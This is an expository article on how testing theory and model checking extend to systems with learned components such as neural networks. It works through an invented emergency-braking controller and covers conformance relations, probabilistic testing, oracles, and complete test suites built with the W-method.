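# Extending Model Checking and Formal Testing Theory to Systems with Learned Components

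## What testing theory and model checking guarantee for ordinary systems

Testing and model checking are two ways to check whether a computer system behaves correctly. In testing, a tester runs the system on chosen inputs and judges the outputs. In model checking, an algorithm searches every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system for one that breaks a stated requirement. Each method has a theory from which one can work out exactly what a passed test suite or a completed check proves, and under which assumptions. Researchers developed these theories for systems that people had written out as rules, in program code or circuit diagrams. Many systems now contain learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to data. The theories' assumptions often fail for these components, and it is not obvious how many of the conclusions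 still hold.

In an invented example, a car has an emergency-braking system in which a neural network converts a camera picture into a report of "obstacle" or "clear" ten times a second. A controller reads each report and switches between three modes: cruise, warn, which sounds an alarm, and brake. The network is a learned component, which its designers trained on labelled pictures, while the controller is a few lines of ordinary code. In each step, the controller reads one report and moves to the next mode. One requirement is that the controller reaches brake within two steps of an obstacle report, counting the step that reads the report, so it has a fifth of a second.

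### What a passed test proves

The *system under test* is the system a tester examines. Testers often treat it as a black box, which means they only choose its inputs and observe its outputs. A *specification* states precisely which behaviours are correct. A *test case* describes a single experiment on the system. A *test oracle*, which may be a program or a human expert, decides whether the observed output is correct and gives a *verdict* of pass or fail. *Testing Concurrent Systems* (Tretmans, 1999) puts these notions in a mathematical framework. The International Telecommunication Union also has a standard on the subject, *Framework on formal methods in conformance testing* (1997), which it lists as in force.

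A test case for the braking controller might start it in cruise, feed in "obstacle" twice, and record its modes. The controller passes if brake appears in the record. The requirement allows the controller to brake at once or go through warn first, and such freedom is normal in specifications. Tretmans, in *Model-Based Testing*, gives the example of a square-root program. Its specification allows any output whose square is close enough to the input, so returning the negative root is as correct as returning the positive one.

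Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. The problem is worse for larger programs. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N, so a program with a thousand components at 99.9 per cent each has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

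The difficulty is logical as well as practical. Suppose the braking controller passes a finite test suite, however large. We can always describe a second controller that gives the same outputs on those input sequences but ignores obstacles on all others. Both controllers produce the same test results, so a tester who wants to conclude anything about untested inputs needs other grounds for ruling out the second one.

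Testing theory's guarantees come from a *test hypothesis*, an assumption about the system under test that lets finitely many tests support a claim about all its behaviour. Suppose a controller has three modes, receives two possible reports, and chooses its next mode using only its current mode and the report it has just read. A tester who can see the mode then needs only six observations, one for each combination of mode and report, to know the controller's behaviour completely. But if a counter in the code makes the controller ignore every obstacle report after the ten-thousandth, the assumption is false, and passing all six tests provides little evidence about its overall behaviour. The six tests would not reveal the counter, so someone has to read the code or have another reason to believe there is no such counter.

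Even to reason mathematically about a physical device takes an assumption, and Tretmans uses the term "test hypothesis" for this most basic one. A real system is not a formal object, so nobody can prove a theorem about it directly. The hypothesis is that for every real system there exists some formal model which no test can tell apart from it. In symbols, with exec for the observations that come from running a test on the real system and obs for the observations calculated from the model:

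∀ system ∃ model ∀ test t: exec(t, system) = obs(t, model)

The model must exist, but the tester does not need to know it. Correctness then becomes a relation, called a conformance relation, between two mathematical objects: the unknown model and the specification.

With that in place, one can state what a good test suite would be. Ideally, a system conforms to its specification if and only if it passes the suite. Tretmans calls such a suite *complete*, and the two directions of the "if and only if" have names of their own. A suite is *sound* if every correct system passes it, so that a failure always points to a real error. A suite is *exhaustive* if every incorrect system fails it, so that a pass establishes correctness. Either property is cheap on its own. An empty suite is sound, since nothing can fail it, and a suite that fails every system is exhaustive. (Sound *verifiers*, tools that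 never report a property as proved when it is false, carry their guarantee on the positive answer, whereas a sound test suite carries it on the negative one.)

If a test suite is proved complete for all models and the test hypothesis holds, then a physical system that passes the suite conforms to its specification, because its model also passes and therefore conforms. Complete suites are usually infinite. The braking controller accepts report sequences of any length, and one minute of driving already allows 2^600 of them, roughly 4 × 10^180. In practice, testers therefore settle for soundness and run a finite part of the exhaustive suite. In *Testing can be formal, too*, Gaudel explains that, under some minimal hypotheses, passing the exhaustive test set is equivalent to satisfying the specification, and that selecting a finite subset in effect adds further hypotheses about the program. On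 this account, a test report is incomplete unless it includes those hypotheses.

### Checking every behaviour of a model

Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the system as a black box and have programmers write proofs that use its internal structure. Model checking also uses that structure, but replaces the proof with an automatic search. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France introduced it in the early 1980s, and the three shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), their award lecture, reports that Dijkstra considered the method "an acceptable crutch".

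The first requirement is a finite transition system, which consists of a set of states, a relation that gives the possible next states of each, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. The braking controller has six states, each combining the current mode with the report that the controller is about to read. The rules below give the transitions, with two versions of the "clear" column because the first draft contains an error.

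| Current mode | Next mode on "obstacle" | Next mode on "clear", first draft | Next mode on "clear", corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise | warn | cruise | cruise |
| warn | brake | cruise | brake |
| brake | brake | cruise | cruise |

Next comes the property, in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. The usual operators are G (always), F (at some time), X (at the next step) and U (until). The braking requirement becomes

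G (obstacle → (X brake ∨ X X brake))

or in words: always, if the report is "obstacle", then the mode is brake after one step or after two. Some temporal logics can also express possibility. In the logic CTL, for instance, the formula AG EF cruise means that from every reachable state some future leads back to cruise.

The model checker then searches for all reachable states. It starts with the initial states, here cruise with either report, and repeatedly adds every state that one transition can reach until it finds no new ones. Each state has two successors, one for each possible report, because the controller has no influence on the next report. The search ends after six states and twelve transitions. The remaining step is to check the formula in every state where the report is "obstacle".

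The property fails in the first draft. An "obstacle" report moves the controller from cruise to warn, but if the next report is "clear", it returns to cruise and has not braked after two steps. The sequence "obstacle, clear" is a *counterexample*, a concrete behaviour that violates the property. The designer presumably wanted to cancel false alarms, but a single flickering picture can also cancel a true alarm. If the reports keep alternating forever, the controller alternates between cruise and warn and the car never brakes. The model shows this endless run as a loop of two states. A tester watching the physical box would see only a long run without braking and could not tell whether the car would brake later. The earlier test, "obstacle" twice, passes on this faulty draft.

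In the corrected version, the controller goes from warn to brake whatever the next report is. Three states need checking. From cruise, an obstacle report takes the controller to brake in two steps, through warn. From warn it reaches brake in one step, and from brake it stays there. The property therefore holds for every sequence of reports, including infinite ones. No finite set of black-box tests could have established this without a test hypothesis.

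With the correction, a single false obstacle report always triggers the brakes, if only for a tenth of a second. The check still passes because the formula does not forbid needless braking. Even a controller that braked permanently would satisfy it. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can decide whether requirements contradict one another, but that there is no consensus on what it means for a set of requirements to be complete, let alone on how to achieve completeness.

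A six-state model can be checked by hand. For larger models, the time to check a CTL formula grows only in proportion to the size of the state graph multiplied by the length of the formula, but the graph itself can grow exponentially. A system of n parallel processes with m states each may have m^n states, and an n-bit counter has 2^n. Adding a 32-bit timer to the braking controller can turn its six states into about 26 billion. This is the *state explosion problem*, and complexity theory implies (on a standard assumption) that no algorithm avoids it in the worst case.

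Researchers have still raised this limit considerably. Listing states one by one may work for systems with about a million states. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan had the idea of storing sets of states as compact Boolean formulas, which let model checking handle more than 10^20 states, and later refinements reached 10^120. Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a fixed length. In one circuit with 9,510 memory elements, it found an error 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. If it finds no counterexample, longer ones may still exist.

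*Abstraction* replaces the model with a simpler one that includes everything the original can do, and perhaps more. If a property of the form "all behaviours satisfy..." holds for the simpler model, it also holds for the original. The converse does not hold, because a counterexample in the simpler model may be spurious, meaning that the simplification introduced it. In that case, the checker has to refine the abstraction and try again.

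All this concerns the model. The proof about the braking controller covers a table with six entries in use, and it applies to the car only if the car behaves as in the table. Clarke and colleagues call this requirement faithfulness. It is fairly easy to meet for hardware, since tools can generate exact models from circuit descriptions. Software is harder, and in 2009 they wrote that nobody knew how to build faithful models of software and hardware together at the same level of detail. The proof does not cover a dropped message between the controller and the brakes, or a compiler that mistranslates one line. Tretmans remarks that even the most formal verifier accepts that one should still test a verified system, because the compiler or the verifier may not have been verified. Testing examines the real system but covers only a little of its behaviour, so engineers of critical systems have good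 reason to want model checking as well, which covers all the behaviour of the model.

### What changes when a component is learned

The checked property constrains the controller only after the network reports an obstacle. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the network outputs "clear", the controller stays in cruise and the property still holds. Passengers care whether the car brakes for actual obstacles, and that depends on the network.

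Adding the network to the model is difficult because the network has no table of rules to copy. It consists of layers of arithmetic with perhaps millions of fitted numbers, all open to inspection, but none of them corresponds to a rule about pedestrians. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, grants that one could in theory derive a behavioural model from the arithmetic, but argues that the nonlinear functions and the complexity of the structure make this impractical, leaving only black-box testing. That is a little too strong, because there are tools that check trained networks against a specification. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a family of these tools and a competition that compares them, but note that the tools scale poorly and can express only a limited range of properties.

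There are also too many possible inputs to test one by one. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades each, can take about 10^24,082 different values, far more than the number of inputs to Dijkstra's multiplier. Sifakis notes that exhaustive black-box testing is possible only for systems without memory on finite domains. A network that classifies single pictures meets both conditions, but has too many inputs for this to be practical. For the controller, a hypothesis reduced an infinite set of sequences to six cases, and anyone could confirm it by reading the code. For the network, it is far from clear which hypothesis would let ten thousand test pictures stand for all the others, or what one would read to confirm it.

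Often the specification is missing as well. The controller's requirement fits on one line, but nobody has a formula that separates pictures with an obstacle from pictures without one. Developers instead use labelled pictures, which give the right answer only for those pictures. Farrell and colleagues list specifying perception as an open problem and note that even stating the property of interest for a learning system can be hard. Their examples range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to letting people pass "when culturally appropriate".

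Sifakis (2026), a founder of model checking, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that trust in traditional systems rests on provable properties and known limits, whereas AI systems "learn from data rather than being defined by design". Safety-critical tasks require failure rates of around 10^-8 per hour of operation, which he considers impossible to reach with AI components at present. Every guarantee for the braking controller came from its rules, its states or its one-line requirement, all of which a person could write down. In his 2023 paper on testing, Sifakis asked how far engineers can apply rigorous test methods to systems that lack these things, and concluded that extending the methods would require new theoretical foundations.

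## Stating correct behaviour and judging outputs

The braking controller was easy to specify and judge because its requirement fits on one line and anyone can compare a recorded mode with it. Testing theory generalises this into a definition of correctness for a large class of ordinary systems. The definition fails for neural networks in several separate ways, and researchers have fixed some of these problems better than others.

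### Comparing outputs after every trace

Tretmans's conformance relation *ioco*, short for input/output conformance, compares two transition systems, one for the specification and one for the implementation. Each transition carries a label, which is either an input that the tester controls or an output that the system controls. A *trace* is a sequence of labels that a tester could observe. Luthmann, Mennicke and Lochau (2016), in *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing*, give the definition in a compact form:

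i ioco s ⇔ for every σ in Straces(s): Out(i after σ) ⊆ Out(s after σ)

Here i is the implementation, s is the specification, and Straces(s) is the set of traces that the specification allows. The set "i after σ" contains the states the implementation may be in after the trace σ, and Out gives the outputs possible in those states. So after every trace that the specification allows, the implementation may produce only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Silence, called *quiescence* and written δ, also counts as an output.

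Suppose the braking controller outputs its new mode after every report and then waits for the next one. A specification might require that in cruise, the controller outputs cruise after "clear" and either warn or brake after "obstacle". In warn, it must output brake after any report. In brake, it must output brake after "obstacle" and cruise after "clear". The table compares this specification with the two versions of the controller.

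| Trace so far | Specification allows | Corrected controller | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | silence | silence | silence |
| obstacle | warn or brake | warn | warn |
| obstacle, warn, obstacle | brake | brake | brake |
| obstacle, warn, clear | brake | brake | cruise |

The corrected controller conforms. It never brakes immediately, although the specification allows this, because conformance only requires its outputs to be a subset of those allowed. The first draft fails in the last row, where it outputs cruise but the specification allows only brake. The table omits traces that start from brake or contain only clear reports, where all three columns agree.

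A third controller might freeze at its first obstacle report. Its only output is then silence, which is neither warn nor brake, so it fails. If silence did not count as an output, the controller's set of outputs would be empty, and it would conform because the empty set is a subset of every set.

Luthmann and colleagues also list weaknesses of ioco. If the specification has no transition for some input, no test sends that input and the implementation may react to it in any way. A specification of the braking system that mentions only daylight pictures places no limits on what happens after a night picture. A specification also cannot distinguish an output that must be possible from one that merely may be. Their own relation uses models with separate "must" and "may" transitions and a special state for inputs that the implementation has to refuse.

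### Where subset inclusion breaks down

Now suppose the neural network receives a picture that contains a pedestrian. If the specification allows only "obstacle", a single miss in a million pictures makes the network incorrect, and probably no real network conforms. If it allows both "obstacle" and "clear", a network that always outputs "clear" conforms. A set of allowed outputs cannot express a requirement between these two, because each output is either in the set or not.

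A trained network with fixed parameters normally computes the same output from the same picture. *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, a survey by Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), overgeneralises when it attributes much of the difficulty to non-determinism, meaning that a learned component can give different outputs for the same input in consecutive runs. Randomness comes from elsewhere, such as camera noise or the random choice of words in a language model. Even a deterministic network has a miss rate, because the pictures vary, and ioco cannot express that rate.

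Numerical outputs cause a different problem. If the network estimates the distance to an obstacle as 23.41 metres and the specification gives 23.40, the outputs differ and the network fails. These examples also all assume that somebody knows whether the picture contains a pedestrian, but there is no formal definition of what counts as one. The theory has good answers for rates and numbers, but much weaker ones for this lack of a definition.

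### Adding probabilities

Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015), in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*, extended the relation to systems that make random choices. In their models, a transition leads to a probability distribution over outputs and next states. A model can also leave a choice open, for example by offering two distributions without saying which one applies. An imaginary scheduler makes these open choices, possibly at random, and then every trace has a definite probability. The result is a *trace distribution*. Their relation, *pioco*, is

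i pioco s ⇔ for every length k and every trace distribution H of s with length k: outcont(H, i, k) ⊆ outcont(H, s, k)

where outcont(H, i, k) contains every trace distribution that the implementation can produce by matching H for k steps and then giving one more output. The formula has the same shape as ioco, but the sets now contain probability distributions instead of single outputs.

*Model-based testing of probabilistic systems* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2017) bases a testing method on this relation. Each test gets two verdicts, because a single run cannot show that a probability is wrong. The functional verdict is the usual one, where a test fails if it produces an output that the specification does not allow. For the statistical verdict, the tester repeats the test many times and uses a hypothesis test to compare the observed frequencies with the specified probabilities.

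Their example is a music player with a shuffle button, which should choose between two songs with equal probability and do so again for each following song. In 100 runs of two songs each, every one of the four possible orders should occur about 25 times. A sample gives 15, 24, 26 and 35. The χ² statistic adds up the squared deviations, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = (10² + 1² + 1² + 10²) / 25 = 8.08

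A tester who accepts a 10 per cent risk of rejecting a correct player compares this χ² value with a critical value of 6.25 and rejects the player. At a risk of 1 per cent, the critical value is 11.34 and the same player passes. The verdict therefore depends on the risk the tester accepts as well as on the player. The sample would fit a player that chooses the first song 40 per cent of the time, for which χ² is only 0.257.

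Both songs are legal outputs, so this player conforms under ioco. So does a player that strictly alternates the two songs. Counting songs would not detect the alternation either, because each song makes up half the total. Comparing whole traces would detect it, because 100 runs would contain no repeated song, which gives a χ² of at least 100.

The guarantee is weaker than before, because a correct system fails with a probability up to the chosen risk and an incorrect one may pass, although the chance of that approaches zero as the number of runs grows. The method also assumes that the same trace distribution governs every run. When the specification leaves choices open, the tester has to find the scheduler that best explains the sample, which is NP-hard in general. Repeated runs also take time. For programs with random choices, *ProbTest* (2025) reports a unit-testing method that often needs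 fewer than 1,000 runs, about a quarter as many as a competing method based on hypothesis tests.

A specification for the pedestrian network would naturally set a limit, say that the network misses at most 1 per cent of pedestrians. If it instead required a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent, the hypothesis test would, with enough runs, reject a network that misses only 0.1 per cent. After a picture with a pedestrian, the specification can express the limit as an open choice between two distributions, one with a 1 per cent chance of "clear" and one with no chance of it. A scheduler may mix the two at random, so every miss rate from 0 to 1 per cent conforms.

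Someone still has to supply the 1 per cent and the set of pictures it applies to. Gerhold and Stoelinga tried their method on a dice simulator and two communication protocols, where the designers had chosen the probabilities. The designers of a trained network don't choose its miss rate, which may be quite different on a sunny street and in heavy rain.

### Tolerances in time and value

Numerical outputs need a tolerance in time as well as in value. Suppose the brake pressure in the design model jumps from 0 to 80 bar exactly 0.20 seconds after the report, and in the real car it jumps to 78 bar after 0.22 seconds. Most engineers would call this a good match. But at 0.21 seconds the model is at 80 bar and the car is at 0, so comparing them at equal times gives an error of 80 bar, and a value tolerance wide enough to allow that error would also accept a car whose brake pressure stays at 0.

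In 2014, Houssam Abbas, Hans Mittelmann and Georgios Fainekos published a conformance relation that allows small errors in both time and value. Two signals are close if each signal's value at every moment is within ε of the other's value at some moment no more than τ away. With τ = 0.03 seconds and ε = 5 bar, the car conforms to the model. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (2016) combined this relation with an earlier one by Michiel van Osch.

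*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) shows how to write this closeness as a temporal-logic formula. It makes copies of one signal, each shifted by a slightly different amount of time, up to τ in both directions. The formula then states that at every moment the other signal lies within ε of at least one copy. Engineers can use existing tools for finding violations of temporal properties to search for an input on which the model and the car are not this close.

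Real brakes also vary from one run to the next, and a single bad run should not always count as non-conformance. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, call two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if

Prob(d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two systems' output signals for the same input and d is a distance between signals, such as the largest difference at any moment. They considered comparing the two probability distributions directly and rejected the idea. Take one system whose output is always 0 and another whose output is always 0.001. The outputs are almost identical, yet the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is infinite. Conversely, two systems that each pick a number at random from the same wide range have a divergence of zero, although their outputs are usually far apart.

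The second case also shows that, under their definition, a very noisy system may fail to conform to an identical copy of itself. The shuffling music player would be an example, since two correct players often play different songs. The definition therefore suits systems whose randomness is an unwanted disturbance around one intended behaviour. Pioco is the better choice when the randomness is part of the requirement.

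Engineers can check this definition with very little mathematics. They run both systems k times under the same random inputs, sort the k distances in ascending order, and take the one at position p, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. The distance from the next run is then no larger than this one with probability at least 1 − δ. This method, called conformal prediction, works because a new distance is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Engineers don't need to know the distribution, but the runs must be independent and all come from it.

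Qin and colleagues tried this on two versions of a simple simulated car with δ = 0.05. They obtained a bound of 0.78 from 50 runs and 0.71 from 3,000 runs. In 1,000 new runs, the distance stayed within the first bound 98.7 per cent of the time and within the second 95.2 per cent of the time. So 50 runs were enough to give a usable bound, and using 3,000 tightened it by only 9 per cent.

So far, the inputs have been random. For inputs that an attacker might choose, Qin and colleagues require the bound to hold for the worst input. Their algorithm tests a grid of inputs and allows for how much the distance between the outputs could change between grid points. It estimates the rate of change by measuring it for randomly sampled pairs of inputs and taking a high quantile. This looks like a gap in the argument, because the steepest change may lie between two unsampled inputs, and a quantile does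 not bound it. Learned components are also most likely to fail where the output changes steeply. Marijan and Gotlieb describe *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, is a temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as speed or pressure. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators carry time limits. For example,

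G[0,10] (gap ≥ 1)

means that for the next ten seconds the gap between the car and the pedestrian is always at least one metre. Besides a yes or no, STL has a numerical score called *robustness*. The inequality "gap ≥ 1" scores the gap minus 1. For "always" one takes the lowest score in the time interval, and for "eventually" the highest. For "and" one takes the lower of two scores, for "or" the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. If the final score is positive, the formula holds, and if it is negative, the formula fails.

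Three test drives with smallest gaps of 3.2, 1.1 and 0.7 metres thus score 2.2, 0.1 and −0.3. An ordinary pass-or-fail verdict is the same for the first two, but the score shows that the second car came within ten centimetres of failing. The score depends on units, however. If a formula combines a gap in metres with a pressure in bar, margins of 0.1 metres and 0.1 bar count as equally narrow, which makes little physical sense unless someone rescales them.

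The score also makes the earlier tolerances more useful. If two signals never differ by more than ε, their scores differ by at most ε, as long as the inequalities are as simple as the one above. Qin and colleagues use this to prove a *transference* theorem. If the first system scores at least c with probability 1 − δ′, and the two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant, then the second system scores at least c − ε with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. The proof adds the two failure probabilities.

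For instance, suppose a simulated car scores at least 2.2 in 95 per cent of drives, and the real car stays within 0.7 metres of the simulation in 95 per cent of drives. Then, in at least 90 per cent of drives, the real car scores at least 1.5, which means it keeps a gap of at least 2.5 metres. After a change to the car, engineers only need to measure its distance from the simulation again, rather than repeat the tests for every property.

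But evaluating the formula requires measuring the gap to the pedestrian. This is trivial in a simulator, because the program placed the pedestrian. On the road, the only source for that measurement may be the network under test. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian, the recording won't include any small gap to that pedestrian, and the drive will get an excellent score.

### When nobody has written down the right answer

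Software testers face the *oracle problem* when they can run a system but cannot tell whether its output is correct. The problem predates modern machine learning, and Marijan and Gotlieb trace it to Elaine Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" programs. For a neural network, it arises with every unlabelled picture.

Labelling pictures is expensive, so it helps to choose them well. Marijan and Gotlieb describe DeepGini, a method that prioritises pictures for which the network assigns similar probabilities to several answers. This is a sensible way to find mistakes the network makes with low confidence, but it will tend to miss those made with high confidence, which may be the worst ones in a braking system.

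Weyuker suggested using a *pseudo-oracle*. The tester gives the same inputs to several systems that satisfy the same specification and treats any disagreement as a sign of an error. Marijan and Gotlieb point out that this multiplies the cost and that independent programs often contain the same mistakes. They raise a related objection to DeepXplore, a tool that compares several neural networks, because it may miss an error that all the networks make. Networks trained on similar pictures probably fail on the same pictures.

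*Metamorphic testing* needs only one system. The tester does not know the right answer for any single input but does know how the answers for two related inputs should be connected. If we mirror a picture of a street, the pedestrians in it should appear in mirrored positions:

network(mirror(x)) = mirror(network(x))

In a picture 100 pixels wide, the network might find a pedestrian between 10 and 30 pixels from the left edge. In the mirrored picture, it should find one between 70 and 90. If it finds nobody there, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The tester learns this without looking at the picture, so they can run the test on millions of unlabelled pictures.

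The conclusion is only as reliable as the relation. An exact mirror relation is too strict, because a box that is one pixel off would violate it, so testers need tolerances here as well. Other relations hold for most pictures but not all. Suppose a tester adds artificial fog to 1,000 pictures of pedestrians and expects the network to still find the pedestrians. In 30 pictures the fog hides the pedestrian completely, and the network correctly reports "clear". In 10 others the network misses a visible pedestrian. The tester gets 40 alarms, 30 of them false. Artificial pictures may also look unlike anything a camera would record. Marijan and Gotlieb report this complaint about DeepTest, a tool that changes the contrast, scale and sharpness of road images. They add that writing good relations takes a lot of work when the input space is large.

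More fundamentally, metamorphic testing cannot catch a mistake that the network makes consistently. Better relations reduce this problem but do not remove it. A network that outputs "clear" for every picture satisfies the mirror relation. A tester could catch it by adding a relation requiring the answer to change to "obstacle" when a pedestrian is pasted into an empty street. But a network that fails to recognise only people in wheelchairs would still pass both tests unless the tester thought to paste in someone in a wheelchair.

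### Judges that make mistakes

When outputs are free text, even relations between them are hard to write. Testers therefore often ask a person or another language model to judge each output. Both kinds of judge sometimes reject a correct output (a *false alarm*) or accept a wrong one (a *miss*). In testing theory, false alarms make a test suite unsound, and misses prevent it from being exhaustive, however well testers choose the inputs.

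When failures are rare, a judge that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the outputs it rejects. Suppose that 1 per cent of outputs are real failures and that the judge has a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent. In 10,000 outputs, the judge produces these numbers:

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
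| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 2.9 per cent of the outputs, almost three times the true failure rate, and 69 per cent of the flags are false. Correct outputs outnumber failures 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones.

If the error rates of the judge are known, a tester can correct the total:

true failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

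Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01, which is right. But the result is very sensitive to the judge's false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 2.5 per cent, the same 288 flags imply a failure rate of 0.43 per cent, and if it is 2.88 per cent, they imply no failures at all. To measure a failure rate of 1 per cent, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. That takes thousands of outputs whose correctness has been checked another way, and the tester used the judge because there was no other way to check them.

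A second judge helps more with the individual flags. If another judge with the same error rates examines the 288 flagged outputs, it confirms about 81 of the real failures and only about 4 of the false alarms. However, requiring both judges to agree means missing 19 of the 100 failures instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, which is probably untrue of two copies of the same language model or two people following the same ambiguous instructions.

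### A model checker as the oracle

An exact oracle is available if a language model has to answer questions about a world that someone has described formally. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, August 2026) uses this idea to test language models that explain the decisions of other systems. For example, a trained program moves a robot across a slippery grid, and a language model has to say why the robot turned right. Earlier studies had judged such explanations against the opinions of humans or another language model, which Gross and Spieker call "approximate references".

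Their method starts from a *Markov decision process*, a model with states, choices of action and probabilistic outcomes. On the slippery grid, the action "right" might reach the intended square with probability 0.8 and otherwise slide to one side. The model checker Storm computes, for every state, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal. It also computes this probability for each action, assuming all later actions are the best available. These values are enough to check many claims that an explanation might contain. An action is best if no other action has a higher value, and a state is a dead end if its value is zero. To find out whether every successful route passes through a given state, the model checker makes it impossible to leave that state and checks whether the goal is still reachable.

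Gross and Spieker put ten kinds of question to three open-weight language models in seven small worlds, including the slippery grid, two classic puzzles and a job-scheduling task. For each kind of question they used up to 20 test cases, choosing those that should be hardest, such as states in which only one of many actions is right. The average scores were 0.85 for Qwen3.5, 0.70 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.43 for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, compared with 0.51 for random answers.

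The order of the two larger models seems solid, but the finding that the smallest model did worse than chance does not. Two kinds of question ask which of two states is more promising or which is safer. In four of the seven worlds, every score on these questions is exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers, which suggests that each score comes from one or very few test cases. Without these scores, the averages are 0.83 and 0.72 for the larger models, 0.50 for the smallest and 0.47 for random answers. The grading of probability answers is also a little unclear. According to the paper, an answer counts as correct only if it equals the model checker's result, yet random answers score 0.48 on this question for the slippery grid. Exact matching could hardly produce that, so the scores probably include partial credit.

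Choosing hard cases instead of random ones had a modest effect, lowering the score in 75 of 220 comparisons, raising it in 61 and making no difference in 84. The choice of world mattered much more. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 and 0.98 on the two puzzles (crossing a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and measuring water with jugs), but only 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. Both puzzles are well known, so the model may have known the solutions from its training data.

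Gross and Spieker call a pass only a necessary condition for a faithful explanation. A language model must know which action is best to explain properly why a robot chose it, but it may know this and still give a false account of the robot's reasons. They also suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same language models in settings with no formal model. This requires the test hypothesis that a language model's errors in seven small worlds resemble its errors elsewhere. The spread between 0.99 and 0.59 within the seven is a reason to doubt that hypothesis.

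## Complete test suites and models learned from queries

Most complete test suites are infinite, but a finite suite can decide whether a system is equivalent to a specification with n states if the tester knows that the system has at most m states. This is the strongest result in classical testing theory, and it includes a method for constructing the tests. It applies to *finite state machines* in which each input leads from the current state to exactly one next state and produces exactly one output. The tester must also be able to restart the system before each test, and the same inputs must always produce the same outputs.

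If the number of states is unlimited, no finite test suite can detect every faulty machine, because a machine can behave correctly for longer than the longest test (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). Testers therefore assume that the real system belongs to a chosen set of machines, called the *fault domain*, and a suite only has to be complete for that set. The usual fault domain contains all machines with at most m states.

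### The W-method on the braking controller

The W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 found independently, builds such a suite. If the corrected braking controller is the specification and the new mode is its output, the method tests for exactly these outputs, so it would reject a controller that brakes at once, even though ioco allowed that.

Each test has three parts. The first is a sequence that reaches one of the specification's states. The empty sequence reaches cruise, "obstacle" reaches warn, and "obstacle, obstacle" reaches brake. The second part is an arbitrary sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs. The third is a sequence that helps to tell the states apart. For the controller, the single reports "obstacle" and "clear" are enough. In cruise they produce warn and cruise respectively, in warn they produce brake and brake, and in brake they produce brake and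 cruise.

If m is 3, the middle part is at most one report. Three beginnings, two middles and two endings make twelve sequences, but four of these are the start of a longer one, so eight tests remain. With o for "obstacle" and c for "clear", the tests are co, cc, oco, occ, oooo, oooc, ooco and oocc. Their 26 reports take 2.6 seconds at ten reports a second. The faulty first draft fails oco and occ because it returns to cruise after the second report.

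*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) sets out the proof that such a suite is complete. A controller that passes responds differently after each of the three beginnings, so the beginnings must lead to three different states. If the controller has at most three states, these are all of them. The remaining tests then apply both reports in every state and use the endings to check which state the controller has moved to, which determines its whole transition table.

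Suppose a programming mistake adds a fourth state. A "clear" report in cruise moves the controller into this state, and it never leaves. There it answers "clear" with cruise and "obstacle" with warn. After one "clear" report at the start of a drive, this controller can sound the alarm but will never brake. It still passes all eight tests, because none of them continues long enough after entering the extra state. The suite for m = 4 has 16 tests and catches the fault with "clear, obstacle, obstacle".

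In general, there may be m − n extra states. Each further input from the states already known either reaches a new one or there are none left to find, so m − n inputs are enough to reach them all. One more input checks the transitions. With k possible inputs, the number of tests is on the order of

n² × k^(m − n + 1)

because there are n beginnings and at most n − 1 endings. Larrauri and Bloem (2022) note in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* that no method does better in the worst case. Newer methods mostly shorten the endings, while the exponential factor comes from the middle part, which a tester cannot leave out. For the braking controller, with n = 3 and k = 2, the numbers are:

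| Most states allowed (m) | n² × k^(m − n + 1) | Tests actually needed | Time at ten reports a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 2.6 seconds |
| 13 | 18,432 | 8,192 | 3 hours |
| 33 | about 19 billion | about 8.6 billion | about 900 years |

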